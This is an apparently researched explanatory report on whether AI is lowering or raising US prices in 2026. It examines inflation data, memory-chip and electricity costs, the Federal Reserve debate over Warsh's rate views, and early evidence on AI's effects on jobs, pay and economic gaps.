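The US consumer price index (CPI) rose about 3.4 percent between January 2026, when Altman made his prediction, and October. Most of that increase has nothing to do with AI. AI has probably pushed prices up slightly, because the rush to build data centers has made memory chips scarce, and few of the savings Altman expects have reached shoppers yet.

### Inflation since January

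In January, consumer prices were 2.4 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026). By May, inflation had reached 4.2 percent, mostly because the war with Iran had raised the price of oil. The bureau reported that gasoline prices rose 21.2 percent in March, which accounted for nearly three quarters of that month's increase in consumer prices.

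In June the CPI fell by 0.4 percent, its largest monthly drop since April 2020. The drop came from a ceasefire that had lowered gasoline prices by 9.7 percent, not from the deflation Altman predicted. Fighting had resumed by mid-July, and gasoline prices jumped again in September. Inflation that month was 3.7 percent. Core inflation, which excludes food and energy, was 2.6 percent.

There is no 12-month CPI figure for October 2026 because a lapse in government funding stopped the Bureau of Labor Statistics from collecting prices in October 2025. The PCE index doesn't have this gap. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026) put PCE inflation at 3.8 percent and core PCE inflation at 3.3 percent. Core PCE inflation was 3.1 percent in September, according to Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026).

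Tariffs have also raised prices. In *Initially delayed, the pass-through of tariffs to consumer prices has arrived*, Mehrotra and Waugh (2026) of the Minneapolis Fed compared how much tariffs should have raised the price of each kind of good with how much faster than usual that price was rising. They found almost no relationship in December 2025 but a clear one by July 2026, especially for clothing, and estimated that tariffs were adding 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to core PCE inflation. An earlier Federal Reserve staff note, Somale's *Detecting Tariff Effects on Consumer Prices in Real Time* (2026), put the effect at 0.8 points in February, so its size is still in dispute.

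### Memory chips, computers and phones

Data centers and laptops use memory from the same few manufacturers. AI companies order huge quantities in advance and will pay more than a phone maker can. The stacked memory that sits beside AI chips also takes up much more factory capacity per gigabyte than ordinary memory. A new factory takes years to build, so in the meantime every production line that switches to AI memory leaves less for everyone else.

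The market researcher IDC says that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of available memory capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29 percent in 2026 and shipments of both phones and PCs to fall about 14 percent, according to a forecast Android Authority reported on 3 December 2026. The expected fall in shipments suggests that phone prices are rising because supply is short, since stronger demand would have increased sales.

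*AI boom drives memory chip prices to 'insane' levels in US* (Business Times, 2026) reported in June that memory that had sold for $100 six months earlier now cost $300. The same month, Apple raised the prices of laptops and iPads by about 15 to 25 percent, according to *Massive AI buildout poses latest inflation threat* (Rugaber, 2026). One MacBook went from $1,699 to $1,999.

The official figures took longer to move. The CPI for computers fell by about 1 percent between September 2025 and January 2026. In the three months to October, it rose at an annual rate of 25 percent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Computer and Peripheral Prices Rise at a 25% Annualized Pace* (2026). Smartphone prices in the CPI have hardly changed. They rose 1.4 percent in October, but this only returned them to about their July level after a fall in August.

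That looks very different from IDC's 29 percent, partly because IDC's figure is an average of what people buy around the world. Suppose a shop sells one phone for $150 and another for $850, an average of $500. If it can no longer get the cheap one, its average price rises 70 percent even though neither phone's price has changed. Something like this is happening to phones under $200. IDC expects manufacturers to sell about 180 million of them in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. People who can no longer find a cheap phone are worse off, but a price index that follows the same phones from month to month won't reflect most of that loss.

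Mehrotra and Waugh tried to measure the total effect of AI demand on electronics prices. Video and information processing equipment makes up 2.4 percent of core PCE spending. Its prices rose 12.2 percent in the year to July, whereas before the pandemic they fell 6.5 percent a year. Multiplying that swing of almost 19 points by the 2.4 percent weight gives about 0.4 points of additional core PCE inflation. More than a third of that comes from the loss of the usual price declines.

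PIMCO's *US Inflation Measures Tell Two Different Stories* explains that the effect is smaller in the CPI because that index gives these products less weight. The most extreme case is "computer software and accessories", which makes up only 0.03 percent of the CPI but 5 percent of core goods in the PCE index. GSFM's *Computer Software And Accessories Impact On Core PCE Inflation* (2026) calculates that the category accounted for 60 percent of PCE core goods inflation in the six months to April.

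### Electricity, construction and spending

Household electricity prices rose about 2.7 percent between March and October, with a third of the increase in October, according to seasonally adjusted Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. Data centers are using more power, but that doesn't necessarily raise everyone's bills. Much of what households pay covers poles, wires and other fixed costs, and a large new customer can take on part of those. Prices rise when the grid runs short and customers have to pay for new power plants and lines.

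There is evidence that growing demand for electricity can both restrain prices and raise them. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that from 2019 to 2024, average electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster. But in the grid region that runs from New Jersey to northern Illinois, the independent market monitor estimated that data centers had added about $9.3 billion to the cost of securing enough generating capacity for the year beginning in June 2025. AI may therefore be noticeably raising electricity bills for families in that region but not elsewhere. Neither result gives a reliable estimate of AI's share of national electricity price changes in 2026.

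Data centers also need steel, electrical equipment and builders. Horwich reports in *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) that data centers are raising the cost of construction materials. They raise steel prices both by buying steel and by competing with steel mills for electricity. Horwich gives no separate figure for builders' wages. Higher construction costs reach households slowly, for example through higher rents when apartment buildings cost more to build.

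So far, the data center boom has partly displaced other building. Horwich reports that the five largest investors in data centers spent $200 billion in 2024 and may spend almost $1 trillion by 2027, yet total private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018. Housing investment has fallen, which hurts people looking for a home, but this shift in investment has limited the overall pressure on prices.

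AI may be raising prices more broadly by making shareholders richer. American share prices rose 80 percent between ChatGPT's release and late July 2026, led by technology companies. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, told Horwich that people spend about 3 cents more a year for each extra dollar of stock wealth. By McKay's rough estimate, this adds 0.5 to 1 percent of GDP to consumer spending each year. Some of that spending buys more goods and some bids up prices, and there is no good way to separate the two effects. AI also did not cause all of the rise in share prices.

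### Has AI made anything cheaper?

If AI lowers prices, software prices should fall first, because companies have used AI most for coding. But Horwich finds that the consumer and producer price indexes for software, which used to fall, have been flat or rising since generative AI arrived.

The consumer index is a poor measure of software prices, though, because it also includes accessories such as flash drives. *AI Buildout Adds to Fed's Inflation Concerns* (Hoenig, 2026) reported that the index rose a record 17 percent in the year to June. *What the rise in flash drives tells us about inflation (and AI)* (Phillips, 2026) connected an earlier jump to the cost of flash drives, which use the same scarce memory as other devices. But Federal Reserve economists estimated that storage media accounted for only about a quarter of the rise in the corresponding PCE category between November 2025 and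 March 2026. Software companies also have to pay for hardware, and for tokens if their products use AI, so AI may be making some programs more expensive to run even though it makes code cheap to write.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis planned to remove storage media from its software prices, starting with the August data, and to revise the previous five years. KPMG (2026) expected the August method changes to lower annual PCE inflation by 0.1 to 0.2 points. Mehrotra and Waugh's 0.4-point estimate predates the changes, so a new one would probably be somewhat lower.

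The consumer software index has fallen about 3 percent since July. Cheaper code could be part of the reason, but cheaper flash drives could also have lowered the index.

In professional services, the CPI for tax preparation and other accounting fees fell in August, September and October, by a total of about 2.8 percent, as one would expect if people were starting to do their taxes with AI. But the Bureau warns that the index uses a much smaller sample than most. Few Americans pay for tax preparation in the autumn, so next spring's figures will be far more informative.

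Other services that AI might replace became more expensive over the same three months. Fees for lessons rose about 2 percent, and the price of photography, including photo processing, rose about 3 percent. The Bureau published no October figure for legal services. The CPI has no separate item for translation, customer service or graphic design, mainly because companies buy most of that work. If an airline replaces half its call center with AI, the saving can appear in the CPI only through lower ticket prices, which also depend on the price of jet fuel.

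The best evidence for Altman's side comes from Europe. Horwich cites researchers who found lower inflation in sectors where more companies had adopted AI, and who suggested that AI might be a lasting force holding inflation down. But the sectors that adopt AI first may differ in other ways that lower inflation. Telecommunications companies, for example, might adopt AI early and also face unusually strong competition.

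AI could also help companies charge more. Piero Cipollone of the European Central Bank warns that AI lets sellers estimate what each customer is willing to pay, and that pricing algorithms learn to keep prices above the competitive level. Altman expects AI agents to shrink profit margins by finding buyers the best deal. Sellers will have agents too, and nobody knows yet which side will gain more. Horwich notes that algorithmic pricing would mostly cause a one-time increase in prices rather than lastingly higher inflation.

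### What price indexes miss

Statisticians try to adjust prices for changes in quality. Suppose a $1,000 laptop is discontinued and its replacement costs $1,100 but has a faster processor. If they estimate that the faster processor is worth $80, they record a price increase of $20, or 2 percent, instead of 10 percent. They often make this estimate with a statistical model of how laptop prices vary with speed, memory and other features.

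These adjustments greatly affect measured technology prices. In January the CPI for computers stood at about 35, on a scale where December 2007 is 100. Laptops had become much better since 2007, and the index counts most of that improvement as a price cut, so shoppers weren't actually paying 65 percent less for one. The same method should record a price increase when a manufacturer responds to the shortage by putting less memory into a phone and charging the same price.

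AI features are harder to value. An email service that costs $10 a month might add an assistant that drafts replies. Customers get more for their $10, but nobody sells the assistant separately, so statisticians have no obvious price for it and may record no change. If the company also raises the subscription to $13, statisticians may count the full $3 increase as inflation, even if some customers would have paid $5 for the assistant.

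A free chatbot has no weight in the CPI because households spend nothing on it. When someone has ChatGPT translate a landlord's letter instead of paying a translator, the index doesn't capture the saving, as with the tax return that AI prepared for $2.

These omissions could be fairly large and prices would still have risen. Suppose a household spends $6,000 a month and free AI is worth another $60 a month to it. That benefit equals 1 percent of its spending, less than a third of the rise in prices since January. It would also be a one-time gain unless it kept growing.

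### How large are the effects?

A product's effect on inflation is roughly its share of spending multiplied by its price change. The table uses CPI weights and assumptions that lean toward a large AI effect. It attributes the entire rise in electricity prices to data centers, and it applies IDC's worldwide phone price forecast to the United States, although the CPI shows no comparable change in phone prices. Gasoline is included for comparison.

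| Product | Share of CPI spending | Annual price change | Effect on inflation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gasoline | 3.1% | +37% | +1.1 |
| Electricity | 2.5% | +4.7% | +0.12 |
| Phones | 0.40% | +29% | +0.12 |
| Computers | 0.32% | +25% | +0.08 |
| Software and accessories | 0.03% | +17% | +0.005 |
| Tax preparation and accounting | under 0.24% | −11% | −0.03 at most |

The gasoline share is from a year earlier, before the price jumped. The figures for electricity, computers and accounting are annual rates calculated from a few months' change, so they could soon be quite different.

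Even on these assumptions, the four products that AI may have made more expensive add only about 0.3 points to inflation, less than a third of what gasoline adds. Mehrotra and Waugh estimate that electronics alone add slightly more, 0.4 points, to core PCE inflation. Neither figure includes the effect of shareholders' extra spending.

The possible savings are smaller so far, and the CPI's weights limit how much they could grow. If accountants, banks and every other provider in the CPI's financial services category worked for free, the index would fall by only 0.24 percent. A 1 percent drop in housing costs would lower it by 0.35 percent.

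## How have economists, central bankers and commentators responded?

Very few people have responded directly to Altman's January remark, and hardly any of them are economists. Most of the expert debate concerns Kevin Warsh's more modest claim that AI would slow inflation enough for the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates. President Trump nominated Warsh to chair the Fed days after the town hall. Since Warsh took office in May, many of his colleagues have worried more that AI is raising prices, and the Fed raised rates in September.

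### Replies to Altman

The main reply came the same week from the journalist Tangermann, who called the promise of a falling cost of living "little more than a daydream" in the current economy. Tangermann argued that AI was nowhere near making companies efficient enough to offset inflation, and that people more often associated it with layoffs. The article also cited research in which AI mostly failed to raise productivity, and surveys in which fewer people were using it at work.

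The last two points look weaker now. Federal Reserve staff found that AI adoption was growing quickly by June, and output per hour rose strongly in the third quarter, though AI probably contributed little to that rise. The point about inflation still holds, since prices are rising faster than they were in January.

Layoffs fit Altman's forecast better than Tangermann suggests. Altman expects costs to fall because machines will take over work that people are paid to do, so layoffs might be an early sign of this. They are a better argument against his hope that AI will be "an equalizing force".

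Tangermann also suspects that the prediction is a sales pitch. Technology leaders such as Altman and Elon Musk have long promised abundance, and OpenAI has committed to spending well over $1 trillion on data centers while losing billions of dollars a quarter. These are good reasons to check Altman's reasoning, but they don't identify a flaw in it.

One economist, Tyler Cowen, did question Altman about prices in some detail, but that was in October 2025, three months before the town hall.

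### Warsh's case for lower interest rates

Warsh wrote in the Wall Street Journal in November 2025 that AI would be "a significant disinflationary force", according to *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed* (Levin, 2026).

Suppose Fed officials think the economy can produce 2 percent more each year. To get 2 percent inflation, they want total spending to grow by about 4 percent. If AI raises growth in output to 3 percent, the same growth in spending leaves inflation at only about 1 percent. The Fed can then cut interest rates and let spending grow by 5 percent.

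Warsh cites the late 1990s as a precedent. *How AI is forcing central banks to rethink inflation and rates* (Cingari, 2026) describes how Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chairman, kept policy looser than mechanical rules implied, and productivity rose while prices stayed stable.

Warsh is forecasting disinflation, not deflation. He told an interviewer in December 2025 that productivity gains are "the predecessor to wage gains", according to GlobeSt's *Trump's Fed pick faces skepticism over AI-driven growth* (2026). On that view, workers benefit mainly through higher pay, while prices keep rising slowly.

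The argument also suited President Trump. GlobeSt notes that he had publicly urged the Fed to cut its main interest rate, then between 3.5 and 3.75 percent, to 1 percent.

### What 45 economists expected

In February, the University of Chicago's Clark Center (2026) and the Financial Times published a snap poll of academic economists on Warsh's views. One question was about "the likely effects of the AI boom on PCE inflation" over the following two years. Jason Furman was among the 45 economists who answered. The percentages in the table come from GlobeSt, and the numbers of economists are calculated from them.

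| Expected effect on PCE inflation | Share | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Lower by more than 0.2 points | 13% | 6 |
| A change of 0.2 points or less | 58% | 26 |
| Higher by up to 0.5 points | 24% | 11 |
| Higher by at least 0.5 points | 4% | 2 |

Thirteen of the 19 economists who expected a noticeable effect thought AI would raise inflation, and so far they look right. Mehrotra and Waugh estimate that electronics alone had added 0.4 percentage points to core PCE inflation by July, which is close to what the group of 11 predicted.

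Of the 44 economists who answered another question, about the neutral interest rate, 56 percent expected AI to change it by less than 0.2 percentage points and 32 percent expected a rise of 0.2 to 0.5 points, according to Korea Economic Daily's *AI boom could enable rate cuts*. These results are awkward for Warsh, because a higher neutral rate means the Fed has to set higher interest rates just to keep inflation steady.

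Jonathan Wright, a Johns Hopkins economist who used to work at the Fed, told the Financial Times that he didn't consider the AI boom "a disinflationary shock", but didn't think it was "very inflationary either" in the near term. His colleague Robert Barbera thought it might produce either a booming economy or "a financial market crack-up".

American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Macro Outlook* quotes a Financial Times report that top academics had "dismissed" Warsh's claim. That description is fair if the claim is that AI justified cutting rates in 2026, since a rate cut has much of its effect within two years. But the poll does not test Altman's forecast, because an economist who expected AI to halve prices by 2040 could still have predicted almost no change by February 2028.

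### Krugman's objections

Paul Krugman, a Nobel laureate in economics, made the fullest argument against Warsh's position in *No, AI Doesn’t Justify Lower Interest Rates*. He was responding to Warsh, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Fed governor Stephen Miran, not to Altman. He accepts that AI could lower production costs and that this would reduce inflation if nothing else changed.

But he thinks that cutting rates now would be "counting your digital chickens before they're hatched". Impressive technology often does little for national productivity. Smartphones changed daily life after 2007, yet productivity growth slowed. The productivity boom that began around 1995 owed much to more ordinary uses of computers, such as managing inventory at Walmart.

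Krugman also argues that a real productivity boom would probably require higher interest rates. A company that can borrow at 6 percent won't do so to build a warehouse system it expects to earn 5 percent. If AI raises the expected return to 9 percent, it will borrow, and so will thousands of other companies, which then compete for the same chips, builders and electricity. The Fed has to raise rates to keep this competition from increasing inflation. Krugman says Greenspan didn't cut rates in response to the 1990s boom. According to Krugman, Greenspan made an emergency cut during a financial crisis, but otherwise he just held off on raising rates despite very low unemployment.

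The best reply is that high interest rates can also keep the economy from growing. The Washington Examiner's *Kevin Warsh just challenged the Fed’s artificial speed limit on US growth*, an opinion article about a speech Warsh gave in August, warns that if the Fed underestimates how much the economy can produce, it may discourage the investment that would let the economy produce more. For example, if high rates stop a company from building a chip factory in 2026, that factory can't lower memory prices in 2028. Greenspan's example also supports Warsh more than Krugman allows. Unemployment was so low that the usual practice would have been to raise rates, so Greenspan was betting on productivity when he left them alone.

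Relying on AI to lower inflation is riskier now because PCE inflation was 3.8 percent in October, nearly twice the Fed's target. If the Fed did so and the gains from AI came late, it would be adding to that inflation.

Krugman's argument for higher rates assumes that AI raises productivity sharply, so it is consistent with Altman's long-run forecast. But it suggests that prices could rise for some years first, because companies have to pay for data centers before they can use them.

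### Central bankers before the summer

The Fed's vice chair, Jefferson (2026), took a middle position on 6 February in *Economic Outlook and Supply-Side (Dis)Inflation Dynamics*. He said that strong productivity growth might help bring inflation down, but that spending on data centers could raise it temporarily unless the Fed offset the extra demand. He expected faster productivity growth to push up the neutral rate, at least for a while, as people saved less and companies invested more.

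Eleven days later, Fed governor Michael Barr used the same reasoning to conclude more firmly that the AI boom "is unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates" (Barr 2026, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*). He had already raised his estimate of the neutral rate slightly because of higher productivity.

Barr reported that AI had halved the time the Fed needed for a recent project to update hundreds of databases. He also cited an estimate that AI would add 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points to annual total factor productivity growth over the next decade. But he pointed out that the benefits of older technologies are fading, so AI might only keep productivity growth near its usual rate. In that case, inflation might be no lower than people are used to, even though AI would be valuable.

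The European Central Bank was more tentative. In the 23 March speech *AI and the euro area economy*, Lane (2026) reported that companies and workers were adopting AI rapidly. According to the published summary, the effects on overall productivity, employment and inflation were still limited and uncertain.

Four of the bank's economists published a post on 21 April that sometimes comes up in the same debate, but it is about using AI to forecast inflation and is not evidence that AI lowers prices. The post, *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026), describes a machine-learning model that estimates the risk of inflation being much higher or lower than the bank's experts expect. Cingari reports that the model uses about 60 indicators and twice in 2025 correctly signalled a risk that core inflation would exceed official projections.

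By late spring, Fed officials were more worried about inflation. Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, said it would be risky to rely on future productivity growth to solve current inflation, Axios reported. Fed governor Lisa Cook pointed out that companies had announced about $1.5 trillion of data center plans, which meant that much of the spending was still to come. Cook had earlier said AI might push the neutral rate up during the building boom and down later, as productivity rose and people lost jobs, according to Continuum Economics' *AI, Fed and Inflation and Disinflation Risks* (2026). If so, Krugman and Warsh could both be right about interest rates, Krugman now and Warsh in ten years.

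### Williams's race between supply and demand

On 9 July John Williams, president of the New York Fed, said demand from AI was the cause of inflation he was watching most closely. Central banks often ignore a price increase they expect to be temporary, but Williams said he wouldn't do that if AI kept demand growing faster than supply (Capurro, 2026, *Fed’s Williams says AI is now his main inflation concern*). He said that if core PCE prices rose by 0.2 percent a month in the second half of 2026, inflation would be on its way back to 2 percent. Anything higher, he said, would suggest a more persistent problem.

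Six days later, Williams (2026), in *Stability of Thy Times*, described "a race between available supply and surging demand". Demand was ahead, and the prices of semiconductors and power transformers were rising sharply. He was still confident that AI investment would lead to strong productivity growth, and expected the shortages to ease as suppliers caught up. He forecast that overall inflation would fall to about 3.25 percent by the end of the year and reach 2 percent in 2028.

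Inflation has been higher than he hoped, and core PCE inflation reached a three-year high in October.

### Warsh as chairman

Warsh had become more cautious by his confirmation hearing in April. According to Cingari, Warsh described AI as approaching "escape velocity" but warned that policymakers couldn't yet rely on the productivity gains.

Warsh told a Senate hearing on 15 July that he suspected AI investment would raise measured prices over the next 12 months, Axios' *Warsh* reported. He didn't consider a one-time increase necessarily inflationary, because he expected suppliers to respond. By the same standard, a one-time drop in prices wouldn't be deflation. He called his disagreement with colleagues "one of the good family fights".

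Warsh's most detailed comments on AI since becoming chairman came at the annual central bankers' meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, on 28 August. Warsh (2026), in *In Our Time*, mostly asked questions. Will AI cause a large and lasting rise in productivity, and when? How much of the gain will go to AI companies, chipmakers and energy producers, and how much to everyone else? Will the price of older models fall to what they cost to run, while customers pay more and more for the best ones? Warsh didn't claim to know the answers, and Altman's forecast depends on nearly all of them being favorable.

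He was more definite about inflation, calling 2 percent "a firm, fixed target". He also noted that, of the 199 categories of goods and services in the PCE index, 54 percent had risen in price by more than 3 percent over the previous year. The usual share in the two decades before the pandemic was 32 percent. By this measure too, the economy was far from broad deflation in August.

The Fed raised its main interest rate by a quarter of a point in September, its first increase since 2023. On 16 October, Warsh told a conference in Bangkok that central bankers had to treat the surge in AI spending as a "shock". He said it was "hitting the demand side of the economy before it's hitting the supply side", according to ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026). He still expected AI to make the country richer after a "very bumpy" transition.

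That is close to what his colleagues had been telling him. Levin quotes Anna Paulson, president of the Philadelphia Fed, who said that AI's effect on productivity was unclear but "its effect on prices is not". Levin calls Warsh's view a long-run bet and says an AI slump might lower inflation sooner than an AI boom would, because it would leave more memory chips for phones and laptops.

Warsh spoke about AI again on 16 November, at a San Francisco Fed conference. *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that he said AI could "supercharge idea generation" and keep growth well above its long-run average. He spent more time than before on the dangers, including widespread job losses and a fall in share prices, but didn't mention inflation. Many of his colleagues had already signaled support for another rate increase in December.

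The conference was part of a task force on productivity and jobs that Warsh had set up. According to MacroMicro, the task force's leaders are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, Microsoft executive Asha Sharma and Charles Jones, the Stanford economist who developed the weak-links argument. Andreessen expects AI to raise productivity enormously and create a jobs boom, while Jones expects modest effects on growth for years. Warsh has said that the task forces' recommendations will not affect current interest rate decisions.

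In February, Continuum Economics expected the Fed to cut rates in June and September. By early December, the Fed had made no cuts under Warsh. The war partly explains this, but AI hasn't provided the room for cuts that he predicted.

### When do forecasters expect the gains?

Economists surveyed by the World Economic Forum in the spring thought most sectors wouldn't see notable productivity gains from AI for another two years, Axios reported. At the start of 2026 they had expected the gains sooner. AI models improved a great deal in those months, so the economists were presumably losing confidence in how fast companies could put AI to use.

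On 30 March, a team led by Deutsche Bank's chief US economist, Matthew Luzzetti, published AI tools' forecasts of how AI would affect US inflation. The team asked ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and the bank's own tool, dbLumina, for the probabilities that AI would raise inflation, leave it roughly unchanged, lower it slightly or lower it meaningfully, over one year and over five.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Deutsche Bank asked AI* that all three AI tools rated little change in inflation as the most likely result after one year. dbLumina put the chance of a rise at 40 percent, Claude at 25 and ChatGPT at 20, and each gave a meaningful fall only 5 percent. Over five years, they gave higher odds of lower inflation but still rated a dramatic fall as unlikely.

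The tools' answers are weak evidence about the future. The tools learned about inflation largely from what economists had written, so they may only be repeating the prevailing view, as Luzzetti's team suggested. The three tools' answers are also not independent, since the tools probably learned from many of the same texts, and a differently worded question might have produced different numbers. The team also joked that if the tools were wrong, people might need to reconsider how much AI would transform work like forecasting.

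### Who agrees with Altman?

Many investors share Altman's general view that AI will hold prices down. Lichtenberg names Andreessen and Vinod Khosla among them. The argument is that AI replaces expensive labor and makes it easier to start companies, which then compete on price.

Mike Hunstad, who runs Northern Trust's asset management business, went further in April. "It's almost like AI is your monetary policy," he told the Financial Times, in remarks that Cingari quotes. He added that it would be more effective than anything a central bank could do. But he was describing what would happen if AI delivered a lasting rise in productivity, which is the point in dispute. Ben May and Daniel Harenberg of Oxford Economics, however, thought it would be a mistake to cut rates on the assumption that AI would lower inflation, and Goldman Sachs expected more expensive electricity to add 0.2 percentage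 points to inflation in 2026.

According to MacroMicro's summary of his research, the investment strategist Ed Yardeni thinks that AI is disinflationary in the long run but is raising inflation now, and that the Fed is right to respond to current conditions.

Altman's exact phrase also appears in the title of a June blog post by the programmer George Hotz, *AI will be massively deflationary* (geohot, 2026). Hotz expects deflation from AI without admiring the leading AI companies. He thinks Anthropic's critics give the company too much power by believing its marketing, and he mocks the idea that it could end up controlling the future.

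Most of these people would gain if others believed them. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI through his firm, and Hotz founded a company that sells computers for running AI. Northern Trust manages $1.4 trillion, and lower interest rates raise the value of bonds. But unlike most commentators, investors also lose money if they are wrong about AI. Their investments are better evidence that they expect AI companies to make large profits than that they expect low prices. These expectations can conflict, because an AI company that passes every saving on to its customers is a poor investment.

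### Timing, size and definition

Much of the dispute is about timing. Warsh, Williams and Yardeni all accept that AI is raising some prices now and expect it to help the economy produce more later. Altman said in January that things would get cheaper quickly, but by August he admitted that everyone had been too aggressive about timelines. The next two years should settle part of the dispute. Levin notes that new memory factories are due to open in 2027 and 2028, which is about when the economists in the World Economic Forum survey expect most sectors to start seeing gains.

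Economists expect a much smaller effect than Altman does, even if AI becomes very capable. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* describes a survey that asked economists to suppose that by 2030 AI could outperform people at most mental and physical work. Under that assumption, their median forecast was for the economy to be growing by 3.5 percent a year in 2050. In 2021 Altman pictured prices halving every two years, which would require output to grow more than ten times as fast as that, even if total spending stayed flat. The economists may be far too cautious about AI that capable, but growth a few percentage points above their forecast would still be well below what Altman's picture requires.

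Some of the apparent disagreement comes from wording. Warsh and Altman both expect AI to lower costs, but Warsh calls it "disinflationary", which means that prices rise more slowly, while Altman's "deflationary" strictly means that prices fall. If AI brought inflation down from 3 percent to 2, Warsh could say he was right, but Altman's forecast would strictly be wrong. The Fed officials who disagree with Warsh about AI share his 2 percent inflation target, so both sides would try to prevent the permanently falling prices that Altman has talked about.

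## Would falling prices narrow economic gaps?

When Valerie Chapman asked Altman about economic gaps, with women's lower pay as an example, he answered with a forecast about prices. Falling prices could make most people better off without closing that gap. Suppose a woman earns $80,000 and a man in a similar job earns $100,000. If every price halves, their pay buys what $160,000 and $200,000 bought before. She still earns 80 percent as much as he does, and the difference in what they can buy has doubled.

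AI would narrow economic gaps if it raised poorer people's incomes, or if it cut the prices of what they buy more than other prices. Altman's case for AI as "an equalizing force" depends mostly on incomes. He expects cheap AI to let people without money or connections build things that once required a funded team.

### Cheap tools and scarce customers

A team of five engineers costs over $1 million a year at the $214,500 each assumed for Bun's engineers. People with rich relatives or friends among investors can raise that kind of money far more easily than others. If $1,000 of inference does the same work, a nurse with an idea for scheduling software can pay to build it out of savings. In OpenAI's *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI* (2026), a discussion recorded in April, Altman compared the change to the arrival of Amazon's cloud services, which let start-ups rent computers instead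 of running their own. He expects a bigger effect this time, with companies of two or three people and many AI chips.

But the tools are cheap for rich people too. Someone with $1 million can build a thousand programs and keep the one that sells. Altman also expects human attention to stay scarce, so a founder who already knows likely buyers keeps that advantage over the nurse.

A student at the town hall asked which skill matters most now. According to Stellar Moments' summary, Altman named taking initiative, generating ideas and being resilient, and thought people could learn all of these in a three-month boot camp. He based this on his years at Y Combinator, which picks its founders from a very large pool of applicants. Those founders' progress is weak evidence of what everyone else could do, especially people with little free time.

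In the same answer to Chapman, Altman raised the opposite possibility, that AI "really concentrates power and wealth". In April he repeated his warning that with too few data centers, mainly the rich would have access to AI. He proposes building enough of them to keep the price of AI low, which is also OpenAI's business plan.

But cheap computation wouldn't spread ownership. Altman warned at the town hall that companies slow to adopt AI might lose to "a fully AI company" with a rack of chips and no people. Such a company might charge low prices, but it would pay no wages, and its profits would go to its owners. In August, Altman told David Senra that he worried about a handful of companies or people controlling AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

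### When pay falls as well as prices

What a household can afford depends on its income divided by the price level. Suppose it earns $4,000 a month and AI lowers prices by 10 percent.

| | Monthly pay | What it buys, at the old prices | Change in real income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $4,000 | $4,000 | |
| Pay falls 30%, prices fall 10% | $2,800 | $3,111 | −22% |
| Pay holds steady, prices fall 10% | $4,000 | $4,444 | +11% |

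Both outcomes can happen in the same economy. If one household in ten takes the pay cut and the other nine keep their pay, average real income rises by about 8 percent, but a 30 percent gap opens between households that used to earn the same. Prices would need to fall by 30 percent for the households that lost pay to regain their original buying power.

If Altman is right, this mixture is likely, because many of the costs he expects to fall are other people's pay. When a customer uses AI instead of a translator, the customer saves the fee that the translator loses. Whether the gap closes again depends on what work the translator finds next.

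### Jobs and pay so far

AI appears to have reduced the hiring of young workers in some occupations, but it hasn't caused widespread unemployment. The best American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records for millions of workers through June 2026. The paper compares people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI with people of the same age in less exposed occupations. Employment in the exposed group was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group. For example, if both groups had started with 100 workers and the less exposed group had grown to 110, the exposed group would have fallen to about 89.

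Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Companies mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they use it mainly to help workers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these facts early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and part of it predates generative AI. It is also larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys.

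The Danish study *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) found a similar pattern by following companies that first used AI in 2023. By late 2025, employment at these companies had fallen 11 percent below their own earlier trends, relative to companies that didn't use AI. The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time workers. Employment at adopters was 25 percent below trend in AI-exposed occupations, compared with 7 percent in other occupations.

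Again, companies cut hiring but did not change wages. Total Danish employment barely changed, because the companies that adopted AI and shrank employ few people. These companies chose to adopt AI, perhaps as part of a broader plan to stay small, so AI may not have caused the whole difference.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied a group many people expected AI to hurt, Americans aged 22 to 25 who had just finished a bachelor's degree. They used the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for work and their unemployment is usually highest. The graduates' unemployment rate was not unusually high for summer, and it did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching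 raised the rate by nearly 2 percentage points but didn't change the conclusion.

These findings are compatible. If a graduate who hoped to become a programmer takes a hotel job instead, an exposed occupation has one fewer worker, but the graduate isn't unemployed. The graduate may still earn much less, which the unemployment rate doesn't measure. Fairlie and Wu also note that Altman has said he expected AI to have displaced more workers by now.

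The most worrying evidence on pay comes from the investment firm Apollo. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) classified 321 occupations by AI use, based on records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do. They report that real wage growth fell by 6.7 percent in the most exposed occupations after 2023, with no effect on employment. The drop was 10.7 percent for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, while top earners saw no significant change. They estimate that 5.8 million workers lose a total of $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each.

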